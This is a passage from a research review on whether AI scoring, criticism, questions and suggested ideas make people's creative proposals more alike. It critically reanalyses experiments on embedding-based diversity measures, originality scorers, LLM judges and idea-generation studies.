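Su and colleagues repeated their test with other embedding models and got different results for the same sentences. With MiniLM, a small model, mean pairwise distance detected both variety and balance poorly. With Qwen3 it detected both reasonably well, and with E5 it detected balance well but variety poorly. An embedding designed to capture writing style failed to pick up differences in topic, as one would expect. A similarity score of 0.4 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores from the same model.

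Diversity scores also depend on the number of ideas. Measures that add up distances grow with every new idea, while measures based on near neighbours tend to fall as the space fills up. Deng and colleagues found that about 86% of GPT-4o's concepts were unique in groups of 100 ideas, but 48% were unique in its full set of 990, because a larger set gives each idea more chances to resemble another. The human figure was about 99% in both cases. A study that compares 300 ideas from people who had feedback with 100 from people who didn't could easily find a difference caused only by the unequal number of ideas.

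Researchers also have to decide which ideas to compare, and that choice can reverse the result. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had ten language models generate 45,000 research ideas, some from a topic alone and some after reading eight papers chosen by one of five methods. Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas generated without papers. When the researchers pooled ideas based on different sets of papers, the ideas from four of the five methods were 10.2% to 18.1% more diverse than those generated without papers.

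Feedback could also make ideas more alike within each group while barely changing the diversity across groups. Suppose one school's chatbot steers pupils toward proposing gardens and another school's steers them toward skate parks. Each school might find that its pupils' proposals had become more alike, while the council, which sees both schools' proposals, might find little change.

### Reading a cosine difference

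If AI feedback raises the average cosine similarity between proposals from 0.40 to 0.43, similarity rises by 7.5% and distance falls by 5%. A headline could use either figure. The choice matters more when similarities are low. Terwiesch and colleagues found a similarity of 0.221 for students and 0.414 for GPT-4, which is an 87% rise in similarity but only a 25% fall in distance.

The next step is to compare the 0.03 with other similarity scores from the same embedding model, for texts of about the same length. The study might give the similarity between two skate park ideas, and between a skate park idea and a garden idea. If those are 0.80 and 0.35, a change of 0.03 is small. If they are 0.48 and 0.39, it is a third of the difference between them.

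A comparison is also more reliable if the two groups submitted equal numbers of ideas, the study reports how much the control group's ideas changed, and a measure based on near neighbours, such as the tree distance, changed in the same direction. If only the average pairwise distance changed, a few outlying ideas may have caused the change.

Readers may not notice a difference even when its standardized effect is large. The gap of 0.193 between GPT-4's ideas and the students' corresponds to an effect size of 4.15, and many researchers call 0.8 large. But that calculation uses each idea's average similarity to the others in its set, and these averages vary very little. Someone reading two proposals sees only one pair, and similarity varies much more from pair to pair. Researchers have to ask people whether they notice the difference.

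## Experiments in which AI scores or criticizes people's ideas

Scores could make people's ideas less diverse mainly through repeated revision, but researchers have mainly studied whether scores make each person's ideas more original. So far, they have found that scores do.

### Instant scores for originality

CREO, a creativity research laboratory at the Université du Québec à Montréal, developed software that scores the originality of people's answers as they write them. The lab tested it with the alternate uses test, in which people think of unusual uses for an everyday object. In three experiments, with 120, 250 and 264 participants, people who saw the scores outperformed a comparison group. The comparison group got no feedback in the first experiment, random feedback in the second and repeated instructions to be creative in the third.

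The random-feedback result is the most relevant to homogenization. Random scores didn't work as well as real ones, which suggests that people use the information in a score and move toward whatever earns a high one, rather than just trying harder when they see any number. Random feedback also lowered people's mood, though, which could explain some of the gap.

de Chantal and colleagues then tested scoring on a much larger scale, with 36,198 people in the museum experiment and 554 people of varying expertise in a preregistered online experiment. AI feedback significantly improved the originality of both people's solutions to real-world problems and their sketches.

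The museum experiment ran at the Copernicus Science Centre in Warsaw from July 2023 to July 2024. Karwowski (2024), one of the researchers, describes it in a conference abstract, *Czy i w jaki sposób AI może nam pomóc być bardziej kreatywnymi*. Visitors of all ages made more than 100,000 drawings by completing simple shapes. Software that the researchers had trained to recognize originality assessed each drawing. Half of the visitors learned the result immediately, and the other half learned it after a short delay.

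Beaty, another of the researchers, describes the use of language models to assess design solutions and of convolutional neural networks, a type of image-recognition software, to judge sketches. Developers typically train such a network on drawings that people have rated for originality, until it can predict how people would rate drawings it has not seen.

In the museum experiment, the visitors who waited also got AI feedback, so this compares an immediate score with a delayed one. If delayed scores help too, the experiment underestimates the benefit of scoring. With about 18,000 people in each group, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations would be statistically significant, so a significant gain could still be very small.

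de Chantal and colleagues attribute part of the gain to changes in how people judged their own originality. They estimated this with a mediation analysis, which calculates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The researchers controlled who got feedback but not how people judged themselves, so this explanation is less secure than the gain itself.

In a preregistered study by de Chantal, Houde-Labrecque and colleagues, 230 people did three alternate uses tests, and some got feedback on the first two. Those who had received feedback were still more original on the third test, when nobody got any. But they were no better than the others at rating the originality of their own ideas, because both groups were already fairly accurate. This complicates Beaty's claim that feedback helps people evaluate their ideas more accurately.

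Both could be partly right if feedback changes how demanding people are of their own ideas. For example, someone may learn that their first five uses for a brick are all dull without getting better at ranking them. Either way, if people keep applying what they learned from a scorer after it is gone, any convergence it causes could last too.

### Why higher originality does not mean higher diversity

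These studies report gains in originality, but people's ideas can become more alike even as individual ideas improve, as happened in Doshi and Hauser's short-story experiment.

Researchers often score originality by semantic distance, which is how far an answer lies from the object in the question. Suppose the embedding of "swimming pool" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Four residents each write a draft whose embedding has 0.8 as its first number, 0.6 as one of the other four, and 0 for the rest. The 0.6 is in a different position for each resident. Every draft then has a cosine distance of 0.2 from "swimming pool" and 0.36 from every other draft.

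The residents see their scores and revise until they reach 0.6 on the first and 0.8 on another. They could do this by each going further in their own direction or by all choosing the same direction.

| | Distance from "swimming pool" (originality) | Average distance between residents' ideas (collective diversity) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Revisions, each in its own direction | 0.4 | 0.64 |
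| Revisions, all in the same direction | 0.4 | 0 |

Originality doubles in both cases, so an experimenter who looked only at the scores could not tell whether a pool contained four very different proposals or four copies of one.

Human raters often count an idea as original partly because few other people in the sample had it. This protects diversity to some extent, since an idea's score falls as it becomes more common. When a scorer is trained in advance, like the one in Warsaw, its scores don't depend on what other visitors draw. If turning a curved line into a dragon earned a high score in July, it would still earn one after a thousand visitors had drawn dragons.

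Researchers could use the museum drawings to check whether this happened. They could take equal numbers of drawings from visitors with immediate and delayed scores, all made from the same starting shape, and compare the distances between drawings within each group. Random assignment would support this comparison, as it does the originality result.

### Criticism from a dissenting AI

Chatbots tend to praise whatever people show them. Bouter and Saunders (2025), in *When AI Says No*, tested whether an AI that disagrees would be more useful. They gave 22 people a short story, "Casabianca", without its ending. Each participant wrote three endings, received comments on each from Meta's model Llama 3.1, and then wrote three more, which could build on the earlier ones. One version of the model's instructions used phrases such as "devil's advocate", and the other replaced them with agreeable ones.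 Both versions required the model to hide its attitude and give actionable feedback in at most ten sentences.

Three experts in literature, linguistics and the performing arts ranked the 66 final endings by creativity. All three ranked the endings from the dissenting group higher on average, but the difference was significant for only one expert (p = 0.041, against 0.254 and 0.404 for the others). The combined ranking gave p = 0.111 in a one-sided test, which only considers whether dissent helps. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would give about 0.22.

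The experiment was too small to rule out either a useful benefit or no benefit. The experts agreed with one another moderately at best. People in the dissenting group found the system somewhat harder to use and reported a little more anxiety, although the anxiety result was not significant either.

Bouter and Saunders did not measure how alike the endings were, and they had no group that revised without AI. A devil's advocate might make endings more varied by arguing against each writer's particular choice, or more alike if most writers start with the tragic ending and the obvious alternative is a rescue. Comparing embeddings of the first and final endings in both groups would give a rough indication of whether the endings became more alike, but 22 writers are too few for a firm conclusion.

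Receiving criticism may matter more than its tone. In *Critical feedback impacts creative ideation and brain oscillations*, a professor gave engineering students either supportive or unsupportive criticism halfway through an idea task. Both groups then produced fewer ideas, but more of them were highly original. Having fewer ideas is a drawback for a council that wants a wide choice, and an average originality score would not show it.

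Criticism can include a solution or leave it to the person. *VizCrit* (2026) tested both with 36 novice designers. Feedback that included solutions improved their designs, and they felt more creative. The researchers suspect that repeated rounds of feedback and a sense of progress inflated that feeling. They argue that feedback that only points out problems encourages people to reflect on their own work.

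### What AI judges reward

Whether scores pull people's ideas together depends on what AI judges reward, and on whether different models reward the same things.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, asked six language models to rate the importance of 26 standards that people use to judge creativity. On average, the models rated 17 of them as important. Most of the highest-ranked standards concerned novelty, and the models also treated enjoyment as important. They gave little weight to context, such as whether a product is fashionable or has a well-known brand. In a later study with 1,195 participants, that kind of information changed people's ratings of products but had little effect on the models' ratings.

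Each model treated a different set of standards as important. There were 20 each for GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast, 14 each for DeepSeek V3 and ERNIE 3.5, 12 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers then collected 1,103 ideas from 293 people for two workplace problems and a water conservation task. Three trained raters and the six models scored every idea.

| Model | Standards treated as important (of 26) | Correlation with human ratings |
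|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 20 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14 | 0.46 |
| ERNIE 3.5 | 14 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 0.41 |
| Average of all six | | 0.50 |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that choosing an AI judge is a consequential decision, because different models recognize different ideas as creative. Their own numbers suggest that the choice matters less than that. Averaging several judges normally cancels out their individual errors, so the average should agree with people better than a typical single judge does. If *k* judges have an average correlation *r* with people and an average correlation *ρ* with one another, and spread their scores equally widely, then

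correlation of the averaged scores with people = *r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*))

Here *k* is 6, *r* is 0.46 and the left side is 0.50, so *ρ* is about 0.8. If the models had agreed with one another at only 0.3, their average would have reached about 0.71. So the six models probably agreed with one another far more than any of them agreed with people, even though they listed different standards. This estimate could be off if some models used much more of the scale than others. The models were also small or older, and the leading models of late 2026 may differ. But the estimate suggests that residents who consult six different chatbots would get much the same ranking of their ideas.

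AI judges agree even less with specialists. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses about puzzles in their own preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. It collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Three AI judges then rated the hypotheses with the same instructions. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality, including novelty and feasibility.

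Part of the disagreement arises because the scientists don't fully agree among themselves. Bao and colleagues trained a model on the scientists' preferences, and its predictions matched those preferences better than reviewers agreed with each other. The scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work. If they gave advice on the same basis, each would steer ideas in a different direction.

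The AI judges rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores widened the spread by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale. The judges also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own (7.30 against 6.20 for DeepSeek R1, and 6.67 against 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash). The scientists' ratings did not support that preference.

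Style explains some of this kind of preference. *AI is Misled by GenAI* reports that automated scorers rated language models' answers as more original than people's by a median of 1.46 standard deviations. After the researchers made the AI answers sound more human, the difference fell to 0.80. Someone who revises to please such a scorer could therefore gain marks just by writing more like a language model, which could also raise the computed similarity between people's answers.

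### When shared standards narrow the pool

In another invented example, people use scores to choose among their own ideas. Nine kinds of proposal for the empty pool are equally likely to occur to a resident. Each resident thinks of a few kinds, asks the chatbot to score them and submits the one with the highest score. The chatbot ranks the nine kinds in the same order for everybody. The last column gives the effective number of kinds, calculated here from the chance that two proposals match.

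| Ideas each resident has scored | Residents who submit the chatbot's top-ranked kind | Effective number of kinds submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 22% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 33% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 56% | 2.5 |

Residents write every proposal themselves, but the pool still ends up with fewer kinds of ideas because the chatbot leads them to discard the same ones. If each resident instead consulted a judge whose preferences were unrelated to those of the other judges, the pool would keep all nine kinds, however many ideas each resident had scored. Based on the estimate from the six models, switching between chatbots would give a result much closer to that of a single shared chatbot than to that of unrelated judges.

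An AI judge that rarely gives low marks is poor at spotting weak ideas, but its bunched scores would also narrow the pool less. If the chatbot gave the same score to the six kinds of idea it rates highest, and residents chose at random among ties, 6.1 effective kinds would remain with three ideas each, instead of 4.4. But a chatbot that scores to one decimal place may break those ties, and a resident who wants to win will probably choose an idea scored 7.3 over one scored 7.2.

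The effect on diversity also depends on whether the judge rewards a particular kind of idea or any unusual idea. Lyu and colleagues' models gave the most weight to novelty, and the language models in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity* (2025) emphasized how uncommon and remote an idea was when they rated originality. A resident who hears only that a skate park is too ordinary can switch to any less common idea. People's ideas are likely to converge once they have tried several times and learned from the scores which unusual ideas rate highest.

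Experiments with repeated rounds are the best place to look for ideas becoming more alike. In *Creativeable*, Kreisberg-Nitzav and Kenett had 385 people write stories over five rounds, with or without automated feedback. If shared standards narrow the range of ideas, stories written with feedback should become more alike from round to round, relative to those written without it.

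## Experiments in which AI asks questions, suggests changes or coaches

Questions and suggestions give people more to work with than a score does. Maier and colleagues compared questions with suggestions in their experiment on new uses for car features. They also included a mode in which the model did the rewriting, an ordinary chatbot, and a control group that worked without AI.

### What each group did

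The researchers randomly assigned 95 to 101 participants to each of the five groups. In question mode, participants wrote an idea, and GPT-4.1 replied with a little-known fact about the car feature or an analogy from another field. It then asked how this might inspire a new version. Participants wrote the alternatives, picked the most unusual option and answered further questions, such as who would use it.

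Maier and colleagues describe the model as generating the alternatives in question mode, but the prompts in their appendix leave that to the participant. The model therefore supplied less content in this mode than their description implies, although a good analogy can be a strong hint.

In suggestion mode, the model offered three versions of the participant's idea, each 40 to 60 words long and more surprising than the original. After the participant revised the idea, the model suggested three ways to make it more useful. In the model-led mode, participants wrote a first idea of at most ten words, the model turned it into an improved idea of at most 40 words, and participants could edit the result. Participants in the fourth AI group chatted freely with GPT-4.1, which had no special instructions, and could copy its output.

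### Quality, ownership and diversity

Four experts from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated every idea for originality and usefulness, and participants rated how much the idea felt like their own. The researchers measured diversity by centroid distance (how far ideas lie from the centre of their group).

| Group | Quality (1 to 7) | Ownership (1 to 7) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 6.11 | 0.343 |
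| Questions | 2.96 | 5.71 | 0.379 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 5.24 | 0.333 |
| Model-led | 3.11 | 5.03 | 0.309 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 4.99 | 0.378 |

Ideas were better than the control group's in the model-led mode (*d* = 0.55, p < 0.001) and in question mode (*d* = 0.36, p = 0.020), where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. Neither suggestions (*d* = 0.13, p = 0.366) nor the ordinary chatbot (*d* = 0.02, p = 0.449) reliably improved ideas. The gain in question mode is less certain, because its p-value rose to 0.090 in a stricter check that corrected for all ten possible comparisons between groups. The model-led p-value in that check was 0.001.

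People felt more ownership when the AI asked questions than when it led the rewriting (*d* = 0.57) or when they used the ordinary chatbot (*d* = 0.60; p < 0.001 for both). Ownership with AI suggestions did not differ significantly from either (p = 0.151 for both).

In the preregistered diversity tests, questions produced a more diverse pool than the model-led mode (*d* = 0.76, p < 0.001) and one about as diverse as the ordinary chatbot's (p = 0.984). Suggestions did not produce a significantly more diverse pool than the model-led mode (p = 0.093), and their pool was less diverse than the ordinary chatbot's (*d* = −0.49).

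None of these tests compared an AI group with the control group, which had no AI, and that comparison is needed to detect homogenization. The published means and standard deviations allow a rough version of it. Diversity was 0.036 higher in the question group than in the control group (about 2.7 standard errors) and 0.034 lower in the model-led group (about 2.8 standard errors). It was 0.010 lower in the suggestion group (0.7 standard errors), a difference that could easily be chance. These are approximations, because the distances within a group depend on one another.

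The model-led result reflects both the content of the ideas and their wording, because GPT-4.1 wrote most of the final text. Two of the three model-led ideas printed in the paper begin with "Transform", although the model had instructions to keep the participant's style.

Maier and colleagues suspect that some people in the ordinary chatbot group strayed from the task, which may help explain the group's high score. One participant's list included a steering wheel as a garden ornament and garden seating made from old car seats. Across all participants, experts tended to give lower ratings to ideas that differed more from the rest of their group (a correlation of −0.26).

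Two raters read 20 conversations from each AI group to judge who had done the thinking. In the model-led mode, 90% of participants accepted the rewritten idea without adding anything. In suggestion mode, 25% added nothing and 55% added only details that the model had already offered. In question mode, 60% added substantial material of their own, and 40% went further and added something new to the idea. People who contributed more also had more distinctive ideas (*r* = 0.28, p = 0.032). This fits only loosely with the researchers' expectation that diversity depends on who does the creative work, because the modes also differed in other ways. Participants rated their mental effort at 60 out of 100 in question mode, against 41 in the model-led mode.

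### How far people moved from their first ideas

Maier and colleagues also compared each person's first idea with their final one in the three guided modes. The ideas' distance from the centre rose by 0.067 with questions (95% confidence interval 0.049 to 0.086). It fell by 0.026 with suggestions (0.008 to 0.045) and by 0.089 with model-led rewriting (0.071 to 0.107). They conclude that questions broadened the range of ideas, while suggestions and model-led rewriting narrowed it.

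However, they measured how far both the first and the final ideas were from the centre of the first ideas. This shows how far people moved from where the group started, not how far apart they ended up. Suppose four swimming-pool proposals score 40, 45, 55 and 60 for noisiness. Their centre is 50, and they lie 7.5 points from it on average. If a chatbot persuades everyone to make their proposal 30 points noisier, the proposals then lie 30 points from the old centre on average. By that measure their diversity quadruples, but the gaps between them stay the same.

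The group comparison gives the distance of the final ideas from their own centre, so we can put the two measures side by side.

| Mode | First ideas, from their own centre | Final ideas, from the centre of the first ideas | Final ideas, from their own centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Suggestions | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Model-led | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

When the AI asked questions, the final ideas were barely more spread out than the first ones. Most of the reported gain in diversity came from the group moving away from its starting point in a partly shared direction, perhaps because everyone's descriptions became longer and more detailed. Questions preserved diversity in this experiment, but the evidence that they increased it is weak.

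With model-led rewriting, the fall from 0.50 to 0.31 is much larger than the reported 0.089. But it is hard to interpret, because only this group had to fit the first idea into ten words, and short texts may be farther apart just because they are short.

Suggestions narrowed the pool slightly on both measures. But people who revise without AI may also converge, and the within-person analysis left out the control group. Because participants were randomly assigned, the control group's ideas probably started about as varied as those in the question and suggestion modes, with a spread near 0.37. Their final spread was 0.34, so revising without AI could account for most of the narrowing that Maier and colleagues attribute to suggestions.

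### The same modes with a different task

In a second preregistered experiment, Maier and colleagues asked 640 people to invent a product for UK university students that would cost less than £40. This time they limited every first idea to 15 words and added a group in which participants chose from several ideas written by the model, then chose again from further versions. Students rated the results.

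As before, questions (*d* = 0.49) and one-step rewriting (*d* = 0.50) improved quality compared with the control group, but suggestions did not (*d* = 0.04). Questions again led to a more diverse pool than one-step rewriting (*d* = 0.39, *p* = 0.006).

But suggestions did far better for diversity in the second experiment. They beat one-step rewriting by *d* = 1.04, a much larger margin than questions had over the same group. The ordinary chatbot's pool was also more diverse than the pool from questions (*d* = 0.48). Maier and colleagues write that the second experiment replicated all their key findings. It did replicate the difference between questions and one-step rewriting, but the order of questions and suggestions reversed.

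The researchers suggest that inventing a product forces people to look for a real need, so they treat suggestions as inspiration, whereas in the car task people may have just adopted them. Nobody has tested this. The reversal between the two tasks still counts against the simple rule, predicted by fixation, that concrete suggestions narrow a pool of ideas more than questions do. The more varied pool was not necessarily more appealing, since students were least interested in buying the products from suggestion mode (2.20, against 2.51 for questions and 2.34 for the control group).

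### Comments from two models at once

In the car experiment, everyone who had help consulted the same model. The writing experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* tested whether a second model would keep people's ideas more varied. Participants wrote two short pieces, one argumentative and one creative, on topics such as the most important things to learn at school, with about five minutes for each.

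One group wrote alone. Another had a single assistant, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, which sent comments of at most 50 words while they were drafting. A third group had both models. On the argumentative piece, one model raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. On the creative piece, one dealt with imagination and voice and the other with structure. The researchers assigned these roles to the models at random.

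The assistants had instructions to offer suggestions rather than solutions, so this experiment comes closer to pure feedback than most do. But writers could ask for anything in the chat, and the assistants still supplied some ideas. One writer who wanted help organizing the benefits of following the news got a categorized list of arguments, and another praised the examples ChatGPT had provided.

To compare ideas rather than phrasing, the researchers had a language model reduce each piece to three to five key points, then calculated the average cosine similarity between points from pieces on the same topic.

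| Group | Average similarity | Compared with writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.735 | |
| One assistant | 0.748 | p = 0.033 |
| Two assistants | 0.737 | p = 0.950 |

One assistant made the key points more alike by 0.013, a 5% fall in distance. The effect is small and uncertain. The researchers made three comparisons between groups, and if they had corrected for this by multiplying the p-value by three, as they did for essay quality, it would have been about 0.10.

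The evidence that a second assistant helps is even weaker. The group with two assistants had results similar to those of the group that wrote alone, but it did not differ significantly from the group with one assistant (p = 0.065). Even if the benefit is real, we can't tell what caused it, because this group had both a second model and specialized roles. The people with one assistant were split between two companies' models, so having different people use different models was evidently not enough to prevent the rise in similarity, if there was one.

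Both kinds of help improved the writing, raising scores on a five-point scale by 0.33 with one assistant and 0.23 with two, a difference that was not significant. However, GPT-5.2 scored the pieces and had also advised many of the writers. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters on a subset of 83 pieces (correlations of 0.77 and 0.73). More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one.

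### General advice, and what remains when it stops

In the experiments described so far, the AI had seen the person's idea, but coaching is often more general. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, tested general advice, then removed it to see whether any effect remained.

In one experiment, 460 people took the alternate uses test, with two minutes for each object, such as a tyre or a shoe. In the first three rounds, one group had no help. Another group saw seven uses for the object, drawn from a list GPT-4o had written. A third saw seven strategies, also from GPT-4o, phrased as questions about what the person could replace, combine with something else or remove. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and did a final round with a new object and no help.

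The strategies contained no ideas to copy. They were not feedback either, because GPT-4o was given only the name of the object. Everyone who thought about tyres therefore got the same sort of list, whatever their own ideas were.

In the final round, people who had seen strategies still produced more similar ideas than people who had never had help (p = 0.017). People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from those without help (p = 0.747). The strategy and ready-made-idea groups also did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.348), so these results don't show that strategies have a more lasting effect than ready-made ideas.

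The p-value of 0.017 refers to individual diversity. To measure collective diversity, Kumar and colleagues repeatedly drew seven ideas from different people in the same group and compared them. The groups did not differ significantly while the help was available, even though one of them was using a shared list. After the help ended, the strategy group's ideas looked less varied in the researchers' graph, which they describe as persistent homogenization. They report no test statistic for this difference, so the evidence for it is much weaker than for the difference in individual diversity.

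In the final round, people who had seen strategies were also less original than people who had never had help (p = 0.009), although they produced about as many ideas. Perhaps they kept asking themselves the same few questions about every object. Kumar and colleagues also mention dependence on the help and tiredness as possible causes, since reading and applying the strategies took effort. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

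In a companion experiment, 640 people worked on word puzzles in which one word fits three others. For example, "book" goes with shelf, log and worm. Some people got the answers from GPT-4o, others got lists of associated words as guidance, and others got no help. When everyone later worked on puzzles unaided, the people who had received guidance scored 10.6 percentage points lower than those who had received no help (p = 0.005). The people who had received answers did not differ significantly from those who had received no help (p = 0.682).

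Other evidence points the opposite way. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who had used AI to get direct solutions gave up more readily once the help ended than people who had used it for hints or clarification, or not at all. But those participants chose how to use the AI, whereas Kumar and colleagues assigned the type of help at random. People who ask for full solutions may be less inclined to persist anyway, although the groups had similar scores and skipped a similar number of questions beforehand. This result and the one from the word puzzles both concern problems with a right answer, so they are only indirect evidence on whether people's ideas grow more alike.

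By contrast, people who had received scores for originality in de Chantal and Houde-Labrecque's experiment were still more original after the scores stopped. This may be because a score responds to each answer, while the strategies were the same whatever the person wrote, but that is a guess, since the experiments differed in many other ways. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* quotes researchers who also suspect a "rub-off" effect on later thinking and want to study it further.

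Kumar and colleagues measured the effect only about a minute after the help ended, so "persistence" is a strong word for it. Residents who use a chatbot in March and write another proposal in June are in a very different situation.

### Another person as the partner

All of these experiments compare AI help with working alone, but people can also ask another person for a second opinion. *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, a preregistered study by researchers at Penn State University, compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with GPT-4o. The partners took turns thinking of uses for objects and writing short stories.

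In *Q&A*, McAuliffe (2026) interviewed two of the researchers. Roger Beaty, who also worked on the museum experiment with instant scores, said that when pooled, the ideas from people working with AI were much more similar to one another. Human pairs came up with about ten uses per object and human-AI pairs with about twelve. The AI's ideas were about 13 words long, compared with three for people's. Once the researchers accounted for this, the AI's apparent advantage in originality disappeared. The human pairs also ranged more widely as the session went on, and their lead over the human-AI pairs grew.

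Part of the difference in the pooled ideas was almost inevitable, because the human pairs' ideas came from 136 people, while the human-AI pairs' ideas came from 72 people and one model used 72 times. The researchers also compared people's ideas without their partners' contributions, which is more informative, and found that people's own ideas were more varied when their partner was human. Clin Lai, the other interviewee, suggested that people may have been less engaged when working with the AI.

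Dolan (2025), in *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*, reported that human pairs had a similar advantage over people using AI or internet search, but in originality rather than diversity.

These results show that a human partner may be better than an AI one, but not that the AI did any harm, because the Penn State comparison had no group of people working alone. If talking to another person widens the range of someone's ideas and GPT-4o doesn't change it, the human pairs' ideas will be more varied even though the AI didn't make anyone's ideas more alike. Also, a partner who takes turns proposing uses for a brick is supplying ideas, not giving feedback.

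### How much these designs can reveal

The four experiments have much in common, and some of the shared features limit what we can infer about feedback in ordinary use.

| Experiment | Model | Time on the task | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car features | GPT-4.1 | About 8 minutes for the whole study | Whole ideas |
| Uses for objects, with coaching | GPT-4o | 2 minutes per object | Whole ideas |
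| Essays | GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | About 5 minutes per piece | Key points |
| Human and AI partners | GPT-4o | A few minutes per object | Whole ideas |

The researchers mostly used embeddings to measure similarity. Only the essay experiment stripped out phrasing before comparing texts, and it found the smallest effects, though it also used a different task. None of the four experiments had readers judge whether the ideas seemed alike.

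Each person also had only one short session, which is too little time for people to learn what a chatbot tends to recommend and converge on it, or to get into the habit of ignoring it. Three of the four experiments used a single model, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are well behind the models in use in late 2026. A stronger model might tailor its questions more closely to each draft, or give more persuasive suggestions that more people adopt.

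The essay experiment recruited participants online, and only 247 of the 419 produced two usable pieces. The researchers attribute much of the loss to automated respondents. If some of the remaining people in the control group had secretly used a chatbot, their writing would have become more like that of the groups with AI help, and the experiment would have underestimated any homogenization.

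## Experiments in which AI supplies or polishes the ideas

When residents use the same chatbot to write proposals for their council, it can make the proposals more alike by giving several residents the same idea or by writing up their different ideas in the same style. The council might receive four proposals for a sunken garden, or it might receive proposals for a skate park, a garden, a cinema and a fish farm that each promise "a vibrant space for the whole community". Comparing embeddings may show a loss of diversity in both cases, but the council has fewer ideas to choose from only in the first.

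AI feedback can make both people's ideas and the way they express them more alike, because a comment can contain an idea to adopt or a phrase to copy. Experiments on feedback rarely separate these two effects, but experiments in which AI supplies or polishes the ideas come closer to doing so.

### Early experiments with supplied ideas

Much of this research builds on the short-story experiment by Doshi and Hauser. They had 293 people write an eight-sentence story. One group had no help, and the other two could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, either once or up to five times. Nearly nine in ten of those who could ask did. Their groups' stories were closer to the average story of their group than unassisted stories were, by 0.87 points on a 100-point similarity scale for people who could ask once and 0.72 points for people who could ask up to five times. Because unassisted stories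 already scored about 90, these increases reduced the distance from the average by about 9% and 7%.

The AI's ideas influenced the stories. Stories by people who could ask the AI for an idea once were closer to a GPT-4 idea, usually the one the writer had seen, than unassisted stories were to a GPT-4 idea on the same topic. The difference was 4.3 points, about a quarter of the distance between an unassisted story and such an idea.

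Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, studied lists of ideas instead of single stories. They analyzed data from 33 of the 36 people they recruited. Each person worked on two questions with ChatGPT and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards for people who are stuck, with prompts such as "Turn it upside down". One question was how to make a stuffed toy more fun to play with.

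People's ideas were closer to the average of everyone's ideas with ChatGPT (a distance of 0.24) than with the cards (0.28, p = 0.038). The spread of each person's own list did not differ significantly between the tools (p = 0.352), and people covered about 27% more categories of idea with ChatGPT. This resembles the three residents who each broadened their own list and ended up with the same list. But Anderson and colleagues found no significant difference between the tools in the number of ideas that nobody else had thought of (p = 0.108). They also had no group that worked without a tool, so the cards may have made people's ideas more different without ChatGPT making them more alike.

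The card deck is a small set of fixed sentences, and the researchers had thought it might narrow people's ideas more than ChatGPT did. They think it didn't because the cards aren't about stuffed toys, so each person has to work out how a card applies. ChatGPT's answers looked like finished ideas. About four in ten participants copied ideas from its output, although nearly all of them chose which ideas to copy.

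The third early result comes from an experiment that Lee and Chung designed to measure something else. They had people think up gifts, design toys from everyday objects and find new uses for household items, with or without ChatGPT. Outside raters judged the ideas of people who used ChatGPT to be more creative. *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* (Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the same main results after rerunning the original code on the original data.

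*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) then used those data to measure how much the ideas differed from one another. The ideas of people who used ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons with other methods. In the most striking case, people had to invent a toy from a fan and a brick. Only 6% of the ChatGPT group's ideas counted as unique, against 100% of the ideas from people without it, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school. Nine people who used ChatGPT independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*.

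The two papers are compatible, because ideas can be better on average and also more alike. The 37 significant results make the evidence look stronger than it is, since all 45 comparisons reuse the same five experiments. The share of ideas counted as unique also depends on the similarity threshold researchers choose. Even so, measurement choices can't easily explain why nine toys had the same name. Participants often gave ChatGPT similar prompts, which may partly explain why their ideas were alike.

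All of these experiments used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* (Axios, 2025) reported that GPT-4's ideas in the brainstorming data were more diverse than GPT-3.5's but still far less diverse than people's. Newer models have not closed the gap by themselves. The answers Nguyen and colleagues collected from GPT-5.4 in 2026 were about a third as diverse as people's. The results did change when researchers changed how the AI took part, either by varying the ideas it offered or by controlling which part of the work it did.

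### When supplied ideas did not narrow the pool

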